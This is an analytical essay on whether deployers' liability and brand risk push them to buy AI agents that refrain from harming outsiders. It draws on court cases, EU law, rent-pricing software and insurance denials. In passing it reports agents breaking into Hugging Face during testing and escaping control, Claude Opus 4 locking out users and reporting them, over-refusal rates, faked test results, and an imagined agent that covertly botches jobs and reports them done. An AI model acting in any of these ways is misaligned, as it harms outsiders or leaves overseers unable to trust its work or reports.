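# Business customers' liability and brand concerns as a source of demand for restrained AI agents

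## How harm done by a company's AI agent comes back to the company

Companies increasingly hand work to AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as sending messages, changing files or making purchases, as well as produce text. Some of those actions affect people who never agreed to deal with the agent, and the company that runs it may have to pay for the damage. This gives the company a reason to buy agents that behave well. Can customers' self-interest keep agents restrained toward outsiders without a handful of providers setting the standard?

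A provider trains a model and sells access to it. A deployer is the buyer that puts an agent to work in its own business, and this section concerns the deployer's self-interest. An outsider is any person or organisation affected by the agent other than its provider, deployer or user, such as a supplier negotiating with the agent or the owner of a website it visits. Restraint means that the agent avoids harming or deceiving outsiders, even when doing so would help it finish the task.

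If three or four firms sold every capable agent, they could agree on a minimum level of restraint, or a government could impose one on them. Where many firms compete, some with models that anyone can download and alter, any of them can win business with an agent that gets the job done even when that harms third parties. Restraint would then last only if deployers wanted it enough to pay for it.

### What a buyer means by "safe"

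Suppose a freight company buys an agent to negotiate prices with independent hauliers. Its managers may call the agent safe because it is accurate (it quotes the right rates and dates), secure (it does not leak the customer list), or predictable (it treats similar jobs alike and stops when a person tells it to). Or they may mean that it is legally defensible, so that the company could show a judge its logs, tests and approvals. An agent could be accurate, secure and predictable and still invent a rival bid to push a haulier's price down.

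Legal defensibility is closer to what the haulier needs, since an invented bid may count as misrepresentation. But it protects the haulier only as far as the haulier can discover the lie, prove it and recover the loss. Good records may help the freight company most in the cases where the haulier goes uncompensated. Restraint toward outsiders is the only one of the five qualities that protects the haulier directly. It can also conflict with the others, since a buyer that values predictability may prefer an agent that carries out every instruction, including one to deceive.

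The case for relying on business customers to demand restrained AI agents depends on those customers bearing some of the losses their agents cause outsiders. The strength of this link is the share of harm borne, which is the fraction of an outsider's loss that the customer ends up paying through damages, fines or settlements. This share varies a great deal with the kind of harm and the route by which it comes back to the customer.

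### Negligence and misrepresentation

In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022. The chatbot answered that a passenger could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The answer linked to a page that gave the opposite rule, and the airline refused the refund. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

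Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

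That principle probably applies more widely than the decision itself. As Business Law Today points out, this was not a court ruling. The airline also offered a weak defence, relying on contract terms that it never produced. More important for outsiders, Moffatt was a customer who had used the chatbot, and the tribunal based the airline's duty of care on that commercial relationship. A haulier or website owner with no such relationship would have to establish a duty on other grounds. Moffatt recovered the whole loss that the tribunal recognised, but a passenger who read the same answer and gave up after the first refusal would have recovered nothing.

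In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the text of *Civil Code section 1714.46* on Public.Law. The law firm Baker Botts describes the rule, in force since 1 January 2026, as narrow but targeted. It is narrow because defendants may still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or argue that someone else was at fault.

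Those remaining defences may matter most when an agent does the harm. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The owners cannot sue the agents, because software has no legal personality. The usual grounds for copyright liability are hard to establish against the user, who gave a general and lawful instruction, knew nothing of the copying and had little ability to supervise it. The developer can reply that it sells a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine the human choices behind the agent's behaviour, for instance by treating its safety features as evidence of the care that people took. If courts did so, a deployer that chose a restrained agent could cite that choice as evidence of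 care. Until they do, the deployer could bear almost no liability for this sort of harm.

### Discrimination law

Job applicants are outsiders to the employer whose software screens them, but discrimination law lets them sue without proving intent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, alleges that Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. His claim rests on disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

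Mobley sued the vendor, Workday, which had not employed or turned down anyone in its own name. In July 2024 the federal court in northern California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent, in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), it was enough at that stage that employers had plausibly delegated part of their hiring authority to the software. Epstein Becker Green's *California district court rules that software vendor is subject to Title VII* quotes the court's reasoning that treating software decision-makers differently from human ones would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws".

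In May 2025 the court in Mobley v. Workday provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective action. More than 15,000 have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Judge Rita Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal age law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim earlier in 2026, HR Dive reported, and a ruling on 22 June let claims under California law go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under that law the vendor is directly liable for its own part in the hiring process, whether or not its customers are also liable. In the latest ruling, which Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* dates to July 2026, Lin refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age question.

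No court has yet decided whether Workday's hiring tools discriminated. Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the contested decisions. In November, it asked Judge Lin to break up the collective and refuse to certify wider classes that could include millions of applicants. The hearing on the collective is scheduled for 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

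Mobley gives mixed support to the theory that buyers will demand restraint. Employers can still be held liable, and Mills notes that since October 2026 employers in Connecticut cannot use AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. But the applicants in Mobley sued one vendor with more than 11,500 customer organisations, not the employers, which is sensible for plaintiffs who want a single defendant able to pay large damages. If other plaintiffs do the same, the pressure to build fair tools will fall on vendors first, and buyers will feel it mainly through prices and contract terms.

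### Product liability in the European Union

European law is about to add a route to liability that requires no proof of fault. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and treats software as a product, whether it is on a device or in the cloud. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the date given in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Directives take effect through national law, and some countries are late. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that, as of 4 December, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

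Whether a deployer is liable depends on what it has done to the agent. The directive places liability chiefly on manufacturers. A company counts as a manufacturer if it develops a product, even for its own use, or sells someone else's under its own name. It also counts as one if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Where no specific safety rule defines a substantial modification, it is one that changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee and also raises the risk or creates a new hazard. A deployer that removed a model's refusals could plausibly meet that test. A deployer that runs an unaltered agent under the provider's name generally would not, and the injured person's claim would go to the provider.

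Several provisions seem particularly relevant to AI agents. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The court must then presume the point shown to be likely, unless the defendant rebuts the presumption. No contract can limit what the injured person recovers, although the companies involved may still divide the cost among themselves. In most cases, however, a manufacturer avoids liability by proving that scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

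Under the directive, only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Pure financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim. The directive would therefore not cover Moffatt's overpaid fare or the rejected applications in Mobley, and a company could not use it to claim for damage an agent did to its systems. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same distinction for firms that sell agents under their own brand, which are strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money. Most office agents send messages, move money and edit files, so the harm they are most likely to do is the kind the directive excludes.

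Victims of such harm have to rely on national law, under which they usually have to prove fault. A separate AI Liability Directive was meant to address part of the problem, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt. A new attempt may not have enough votes. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that the parliament's centrist groups disagreed about reviving such rules.

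### Fines, public lawsuits and lost custom

Regulators can act even when no victim sues, though the threat of a fine is modest for now. New York City's law on automated hiring tools carries penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but Mills also reports that a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found fault with the enforcement. In the EU, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI since August 2026. The heavier duties on high-risk uses, including risk management and human oversight, will not apply until 2 December 2027, after a postponement that Mills (2026) describes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*.

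In two incidents in July 2026, AI agents acted far more aggressively toward outsiders than a chatbot that misstates a refund policy. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on 16 November California sued OpenAI over the break-in (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software project and its maintainer during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute described the episode in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and found no resulting harm.

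California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. His complaint treats this as a public nuisance and an unfair business practice. Bonta wants a court to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from these practices. He is also seeking civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) attributes that figure to OpenAI officials. OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

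None of the remedies depends on what Hugging Face lost. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) notes that the incidents OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer caused no reported damage, so an ordinary claim for compensation might have yielded little. Penalties and surrendered profits can exceed the victim's loss, in which case the company would bear more than 100% of the harm. The suit shows that states are willing to act, but OpenAI is a provider and the agents were being tested, so it is unclear whether states would also pursue a mid-sized firm whose purchasing agent had misbehaved.

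A company can lose customers over its agent's conduct without a court ruling. The award in Moffatt would have bought only a few airline tickets, but the case drew coverage in the *Washington Post*, which Business Law Today cites. For a large company, that kind of attention can easily cost more than the judgment. Press coverage does not necessarily lead to lost bookings, though. Customers are most likely to leave when they can picture themselves as the next victim, as a passenger reading about Moffatt can. It is less clear that a shop's customers would leave because its agent had lied to a supplier, and they might even benefit if the lie lowered prices.

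### When restraint pays for the buyer

These routes combine into a simple decision rule. A deployer that cares only about its own costs should choose the restrained agent when

(expected harm avoided × share of harm borne) + expected brand loss avoided > cost of restraint

The cost of restraint includes any higher price for the restrained agent and the value lost when it declines tasks or finishes them more slowly. An expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

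Suppose, using invented numbers, that restraint costs a company $40,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $4m harm to outsiders from 2% to 0.5%. The expected harm avoided is 1.5% of $4m, or $60,000 a year, so restraint is worth buying for everyone taken together. But the company counts only the part of the harm that comes back to it. Leaving its brand aside, it will pay for restraint only if it bears more than two thirds of the harm. If it bears half, restraint saves it only $30,000 a year, so it rationally buys the unrestrained agent.

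If each incident also causes a brand loss of $1m, restraint avoids 1.5% of that too, or $15,000 a year, so avoided liability has to cover only the remaining $25,000. The threshold falls to 25,000 ÷ 60,000, or about 42%. With a brand loss of roughly $2.7m per incident, it would fall to zero, and the company would buy restraint even if no outsider could sue. A famous consumer brand might therefore buy restraint when an obscure wholesaler with the same agents, under the same law, would not.

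A share of 42% may be hard to reach because it is the product of several uncertain steps. If outsiders trace the harm to the deployer in 60% of cases and recover in full in 60% of those, the share is 36%, which is too low even with the brand loss included. The deployer's wealth also limits the share. A start-up with $1m in assets can pay at most a quarter of a $4m harm, whatever a court orders. Fines raise the share, while contract terms that shift the loss to the provider lower it. Insurance also lowers it, unless the insurer charges more for the riskier agent.

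## The case that business customers will pay for restraint

Executives at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argue that safety helps the company sell to businesses. If they are right, buyers may pay for restraint even where the law holds them liable for little of the harm. Restraint could then survive competition among many providers without any agreement between them.

### Why known limits are worth money

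A deployer may have to answer for what its agent does, but its staff cannot check every action beforehand. Suppose the freight company's agent sends 2,000 messages a day to hauliers (the numbers here are again invented). At two minutes per message, reviewing one day's output would take almost 67 hours. The company would need nine full-time reviewers, and it might as well have them negotiate with the hauliers instead. Spot checks are cheaper, but a company that reads one message in twenty will miss about 95% of the bad ones.

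A company avoids this problem if it knows the agent's limits in advance. If tests and the provider's documents convince the company that the agent will not invent a rival bid, even when it is failing to get a good price, nobody has to check every message for invented bids. The company then spends less on supervision as well as reducing its liability.

That can change the decision considerably. In the earlier example, restraint cost $40,000 a year and avoided $60,000 of expected harm, so the threshold for a company with no brand to protect was two thirds. If the restrained agent also saves the company the $35,000 cost of a part-time reviewer, the net cost of restraint falls to $5,000 and the threshold to about 8%. The company may also be able to use the agent for work its lawyers would otherwise have forbidden, which could make restraint profitable even if no outsider ever sued.

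A provider that sells a restrained agent wins contracts. Much of the extra cost is for research and training, and the provider can spread that cost over all its customers, so each may pay only a small premium. Rivals that lose those contracts have a reason to offer restrained agents too, and they can do so without consulting each other.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, made a version of this argument at a public event in December 2025. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" she said, according to WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She compared Anthropic reporting its models' limits and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) to a car maker publishing crash test results. Buyers who have seen one firm's results may expect to see every firm's, which sets an informal minimum standard.

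Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, thinks selling to businesses matters too. He told Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, that consumer companies tend to end up relying on advertising, which rewards them for making products addictive. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said, and he described "synergies" between Anthropic's safety research and what those customers want.

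### Anthropic's filing and its customers

Anthropic also raises safety with investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October as it prepared to sell shares to the public, describes the company's corporate structure as consistent with a commitment to AI "safety and responsibility". This states the company's aims but does not show that customers chose Claude because it was safe.

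An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* warns that agent failures can lead to legal liability, higher security costs or damaged trust among business customers. Because Anthropic has built its brand around safety, the analyst expects it to tell investors more about these risks than almost any rival would.

Some business customers do say that safety and security matter to them. Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, gave Claude to 2,500 developers. Gunjan Patel, a director of engineering there, said that Anthropic "prioritized safety and security a lot more" than other providers and discussed security in every meeting. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, found that Claude stood out for avoiding "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors". VentureBeat quotes both companies in an article that credits Anthropic's commercial success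 to its work on safety. Nick Johnston, who leads strategic technology partnerships at Salesforce, told Kahn that customers in finance and health care had pushed the company to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure.

These are all satisfied customers or business partners, and most praise something other than restraint toward outsiders. Patel and Johnston talk mainly about security, which protects the buyer's own systems and data. GitLab's remark about deception comes closer, but the person a coding assistant is most likely to deceive is the developer using it.

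Safety is also hard to separate from performance as a reason to buy. Palo Alto Networks said that it developed features 20–30% faster after choosing Claude, which might have justified the purchase on its own. Kahn reports that Claude was winning business customers largely because it did their work better, especially coding. The design company Figma picked it for a new product because its code was "consistently impressive". Rivals' models were considerably cheaper, and Kahn suggests that companies may become less willing to pay extra as the performance gap narrows. A later section examines surveys and spending data, which are a better guide than testimonials to how many buyers put safety first.

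Dario Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic is under great commercial pressure and that its staff "make it even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff". Fortune (2025) presents the remark as an admission that the company sometimes struggles to balance safety and profit. The remark is consistent with the argument that safety sells, because Anthropic could be doing some safety work that customers will pay for, such as making Claude harder to manipulate, and some that they will not, such as research on dangers that no single buyer expects to face. Only the first kind would spread through competition.

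Airlines' experience is also a warning about advertising safety. According to Fortune (2026), airlines learned to keep anything that might remind people of a crash out of their advertisements, including mountains, night flights and maintenance work. Pan Am broke this taboo in the 1980s by advertising its own safety. The aviation security expert Glen Winn believes the whole industry stopped using the word "safe" after a bomb destroyed a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988, killing 270 people.

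I doubt the parallel goes very far.

A company's lawyers can spend weeks studying an AI provider's test results and ask for more in private, whereas airline passengers only glance at an advertisement. Airlines can also stay silent about safety because regulators enforce a demanding minimum, which AI agents lack, so passengers rarely have to compare carriers on safety.

### Are other providers copying it?

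Anthropic's conduct is weak evidence of market demand for restraint. It is a public benefit corporation and, according to its filing, must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. It might therefore train its models to hold back even if customers did not care. Similar training by companies without that duty would be better evidence.

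On 14 September 2026, Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for MAI, its own family of models. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the code comes first, the deployer's policies second and the user's preferences third. A model must fail its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. By default, it is not bound by text it finds in files or on websites, and it needs new permission to continue past an agreed stopping point. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (Reuters, 2026) adds that models would have to treat any violation as a failure, which addresses the worry that AI will go to dangerous lengths to finish a job.

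This is close to the product the argument predicts, because a deployer could read the limits before signing a contract. Hennis, whose firm sells training in AI governance, notes that a model that refuses to finish a job may be working as designed, and advises companies to warn their service desks about this.

But Microsoft has so far copied only the document. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company does not yet train its models on the code, but that a revised version will guide their development from 2027. The code does not cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. Hennis therefore tells buyers to treat the code as evidence of the vendor's intentions, which they can check against the model's behaviour, and not as a control in itself.

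Microsoft also did not say that customers had asked for it. The stated aim is to keep humans in meaningful control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Reuters that the discussion had become urgent because of the July attack on Hugging Face, which he called "a warning shot". Fear of new laws or of a similar incident at Microsoft could explain the draft just as well as competition for customers.

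Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has given businesses advice that partly supports the argument and partly undercuts it. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), he urges companies to treat a model as they would any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. He repeated the advice in November at an event held by Australia's Commonwealth Bank, according to *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026).

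Nadella agrees that deployers are exposed: "A model provider's assurances do not relieve us of that responsibility." But he wants companies to put the controls outside the model, by limiting what it can reach, keeping tamper-proof records of what it does and being able to stop it in the middle of a task. He concludes that the most trustworthy system will be the one that requires the least trust in the model. A buyer who agreed might choose the cheapest capable model and spend the savings on software to contain it. Microsoft sells security software, so it stands to gain from that choice.

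External controls can replace restraint for some harms but not for others. They can stop the freight company's agent from entering a haulier's computer system, because the company can deny it access. They are much less useful against an invented bid. The agent has to send messages to do its job, and a false message looks like a true one unless somebody checks the facts behind it. For harms like this, the company still needs either a reviewer or an honest agent.

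### Does reliability bring restraint with it?

Business customers mostly ask for reliability, so their demand protects outsiders only if making agents more reliable also makes them more restrained. There are two reasons to think it might. First, an agent rewarded for finishing tasks by any means may learn to take shortcuts. Some shortcuts hurt the deployer, as when a coding agent fakes a test result, and others hurt outsiders, as when an agent breaks into a website to get data. Training that discourages shortcuts in general should reduce both kinds. Second, an agent that ignores hostile instructions hidden in a web page is less likely to leak its deployer's secrets or be used to attack someone else.

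Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles, a method it calls constitutional AI. A model that learns honesty as a general principle may be honest with hauliers as well as with the company that deploys it. VentureBeat claims that the tools Anthropic uses to look for deception inside a model also catch inconsistent behaviour, and that more rigorous safety work therefore makes models more reliable. That is plausible, but the article supports it with a description of Anthropic's methods and praise from customers, not with an experiment that measures the link.

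The link can also fail because a predictable agent may still deceive outsiders. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work. She described their test as "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" A negotiating agent that invented rival bids on its deployer's orders would pass that test. The comparison with crash tests has the same weakness, since those tests mainly measure how well a car protects the people inside it.

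Proponents can reply that a buyer cannot easily confine an agent's dishonesty to outsiders. An agent that will lie to a haulier to get a job done may also lie to the freight company about how the job went. A sensible manager would then prefer an agent that lies to nobody, even if they don't care about hauliers. This reply is fairly convincing for harms that the agent causes on its own initiative, which the deployer did not want and might have to pay for. It is weaker when the deployer ordered the deception. It also assumes that providers cannot readily train an agent to be honest with its employer and ruthless with everyone else, an assumption that needs to be tested by experiment.

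A second reply is that providers sell much the same model to everyone. Kahn puts Anthropic's business customers at more than 300,000, and the hauliers may be among them. A provider that also sells to the hauliers has its own reasons not to sell an agent that cheats them. If most buyers want firm limits, the provider can build them into the model, and the freight company gets them even if it wouldn't have chosen them. Microsoft's draft code would work this way, because it ranks above the deployer's instructions. But the freight company can avoid those limits if another capable provider will sell it an agent without them.

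## The case that business customers pay to protect themselves and not outsiders

The freight company might well look for that other provider. If its agent invents a rival bid to get a haulier to drop its price by $40, the freight company keeps the $40, which adds up to $400,000 over 10,000 jobs a year. No haulier will hire a lawyer over $40, and most will never learn that the bid was false. Sceptics about customer demand start from cases like this one. A company pays to avoid losses that it would bear itself. It will never bear many of the losses its agents cause, because the people harmed cannot detect the harm, prove its cause or afford to sue, or have each lost too little to bother.

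Nobody gains when an agent breaks a website, but when an agent cheats a haulier, the company using it gains what the haulier loses. An honest agent therefore costs the company about as much as it saves the haulier. Leaving brand aside, the company is better off with an honest agent only if it expects that cheating would force it to pay back more than it took.

Companies think hard about harms that may affect them. Anthropic's prospectus spends 69,800 words on risks, about 30% of the document. But in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that it covers how AI could harm the company's shareholders and leaves out how the company's products could harm everyone else. A prospectus is meant to describe risks to investors, much as a deployer's purchasing department is meant to look for risks to the deployer.

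### Rent-setting software

The best-documented test of this case comes from American landlords. RealPage sells them software that recommends rents. Tenants are the outsiders, and antitrust law protects them unusually well on paper, since it lets victims of price-fixing claim three times their loss. A landlord would lose money by overcharging if it expected to pay those damages in full more than one time in three.

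RealPage's software took in private data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. RealPage used this data to train models of supply and demand, and to recommend a price each day for each type of flat. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that rules called guardrails then overrode the models in ways that tended to push rents above the competitive level. Landlords could reject a recommendation, but many switched on a setting that accepted prices automatically, which made the software close to an agent.

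Some landlords seem to have bought RealPage's software because of what it did to tenants. The amended complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (Department of Justice, 2025) quotes RealPage promising to find "every possible opportunity to increase price" even in a falling market. One landlord said of a different RealPage product that it had always liked how the algorithm used other subscribers' data, and added, "That's classic price fixing." The plaintiffs chose these quotations, and RealPage has not admitted wrongdoing. Its lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the company's use of pooled data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

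Economists disagree about how much pricing algorithms have harmed renters. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, studied buildings in 50 American cities from 2005 to 2019. Landlords who used the algorithms charged less than others in the recession and more in the recovery, as they would if the software simply responded faster to demand. But in neighbourhoods where the algorithms were more widely used, users' rents were higher and their occupancy lower, and a formal test favoured coordination over competition among users of the same software. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the extra cost at $53 a month for each of 4.2 million homes, but warn that this is "not forensic evidence" of collusion. The Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), estimated $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023,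 using a simpler method that assumes coordination took place. Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue that it is not yet settled whether algorithmic pricing raised rents at all.

On 15 October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved class settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Greystar, the country's largest landlord, is paying $50 million, and Bisnow lists much smaller sums for others, down to $550,000 for AOG Living. Greystar also paid nine states $7 million, and so did a Blackstone subsidiary, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*.

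If Calder-Wang and Kim are right about the overcharge, it came to roughly $2.7 billion a year. The settlements cover leases from October 2018 to November 2025, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the official site for claims. The overcharge for those seven years would be about $19 billion, and $360 million is about 2% of that. This figure is crude because it applies an estimate made on older data to the whole period, and because some landlords who used the software are not part of the settlements. If Doane and colleagues' doubts are justified, landlords may have paid for much more of the harm, or for harm that never happened. But the 2% share would have to be too low by a factor of fifty for overcharging to have been unprofitable.

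Liability changed what landlords bought to some extent, but late. Landlords began adopting rent-setting software around 2005, and tenants first sued in October 2022. The clearest signs that buyers changed course came after the Justice Department sued in August 2024. Remen Okoruwa, whose company Propexo connects landlords' computer systems, told Multifamily Dive that one large landlord then barred every vendor from pooling its data. A defence lawyer quoted in Rental Housing Journal's *Some Landlords Changing How They Set Rents* said the most cautious course was to avoid software that uses confidential data. RealPage added an option to remove competitors' data from its results. The landlords that settled have promised that for five years they will not supply private lease data for pooling.

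RealPage's own settlement with the Justice Department, filed in November 2025, forbids it to use competitors' private data when recommending a price, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may still train models on such data if the data is at least a year old and doesn't come from a current lease. Any limit on price rises must match the limit on price cuts, and a monitor will check compliance for three years. RealPage paid no fine. It told clients to expect "limited product adjustments", according to Bisnow's *RealPage Strikes Landmark Deal With Federal Government To Settle Antitrust Claims*.

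RealPage's chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, says the lawsuit cost the company no customers. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim fits the other evidence. In Real Estate News' *How RealPage is turning the page after DOJ settlement* (2026), Wakeham also admits that lawyers told some of the company's best customers to stay away from a product launch, in case people accused them of colluding with each other. These customers were worried about a lawsuit but seem to have kept using the software. Landlords got a more restrained product mainly because courts and prosecutors changed what RealPage could sell.

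### Automated denial of insurance claims

Health insurers have also bought software that saves them money when it makes mistakes. In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company overruled doctors and cut off payment using nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care planning and does not decide coverage.

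The complaint alleges that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The 9,980 denials that nobody appealed would stand, even if they were wrong. The real appeal rate is probably higher. KFF, a health-policy research group, found that patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of public insurance for older Americans, appealed about 12% of refusals to pre-authorise treatment in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals, so roughly nine refusals in ten still stood. Patients who appeal presumably have stronger cases than those who don't, so their success rate doesn't show how many of the unappealed refusals were wrong.

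Denials rose while insurers were automating. A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance arm, had refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The increase suggests that fear of liability was not holding the company back at the time, though it does not prove that the software caused the additional denials.

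Here regulators acted before any court had awarded damages. From January 2024, federal rules required Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances, and the agency in charge explained that an algorithm alone could not justify a denial. A similar California law took effect a year later. In the Minnesota case, the judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 but let those for breach of contract and bad faith go ahead. Those claims depend on the policyholders' contract with the insurer, so an outsider would have had no claim left.

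### Where buyers want less restraint

Landlords and insurers may have tolerated or welcomed harm to outsiders, but other buyers have respectable reasons to want a less restrained agent. A purchasing manager who hires a negotiator expects them not to reveal the most the company would pay. An agent trained to be open with everybody would reveal it, so no sensible company would use it for bargaining. The buyer wants an agent that conceals the figure without lying, but it is hard to keep an agent from lying when each step towards it lowers the price.

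Debt collectors make money by being persistent, and an AI agent can message a frightened debtor every day at almost no cost. American law forbids debt collectors from harassing people, but it caps the damages that a class of debtors can win beyond their proven losses. The cap is $500,000 or 1% of the collector's net worth, whichever is less, which a large agency can treat as a running cost.

The most common complaint is that models refuse legitimate work. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) contains 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. Hospitals and security companies use alarming words in their ordinary work, so they would find such a model nearly useless. Providers have noticed the complaint, and when Anthropic launched its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it advertised that they refused less often than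 their predecessors.

A model that can distinguish dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous is better for everyone, so reducing mistaken refusals need not hurt outsiders. But buyers see every mistaken refusal and hardly ever see the harm that a correct refusal prevented. Their feedback will therefore push providers to refuse less, even past the point that is best for outsiders.

Buyers' objections are strongest when an agent might report them. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, in tests that gave it access to email and told it to act boldly, sometimes responded to serious wrongdoing by locking users out of systems or writing to the press and the authorities. In one scenario it told regulators that drug-trial results had been fabricated. Anthropic presented this as a safety finding, not a feature, and one of its researchers said ordinary use did not produce it.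 The reaction online was still furious. Emad Mostaque, who founded the AI company Stability AI, called the behaviour a betrayal of trust and advised people not to use Claude until Anthropic removed it.

Many of the critics were developers or competitors, not purchasing managers, and Kahn reported that Claude went on winning business customers. But an honest company could share their objection. If an agent handled 500,000 tasks a year and wrongly reported a crime in one of every 10,000, it would send the authorities 50 false accusations a year, each with confidential documents attached. No company would accept that to protect people it does not know, even though outsiders who are victims of real fraud would benefit if it did.

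### Hidden restraint and open refusal

Buyers care about how an agent holds back, as well as how often. Suppose a company gives a coding agent 1,000 jobs and the agent objects to 200 of them. It could refuse those 200 openly, or accept them, do them badly and report them as finished.

If the agent hid its objections, the company would get poor work on a fifth of the jobs and not know why. It might blame the tasks' difficulty or pay for more attempts. Once it learned the truth, it would have to question every disappointing result, including those on the 800 jobs to which the agent had no objection.

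The previous section's best argument for restraint was that restrained agents need less supervision, but an agent that hides its restraint needs more supervision than an unrestrained one.

Open refusal harms the buyer much less. If the agent says at the start that it will not write a certain message, a manager can explain the purpose, change the task or give it to a person. A company can plan around refusals that are rare, prompt and consistent, particularly if the provider has listed them in advance. But openness has a drawback for outsiders, because a freight company that knows exactly what its agent will not do also knows which jobs to send to a different agent.

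A buyer that cannot tell which kind of restraint a model has may reasonably prefer a less scrupulous model whose failures are what they appear to be.

### A risk that no single company can lower

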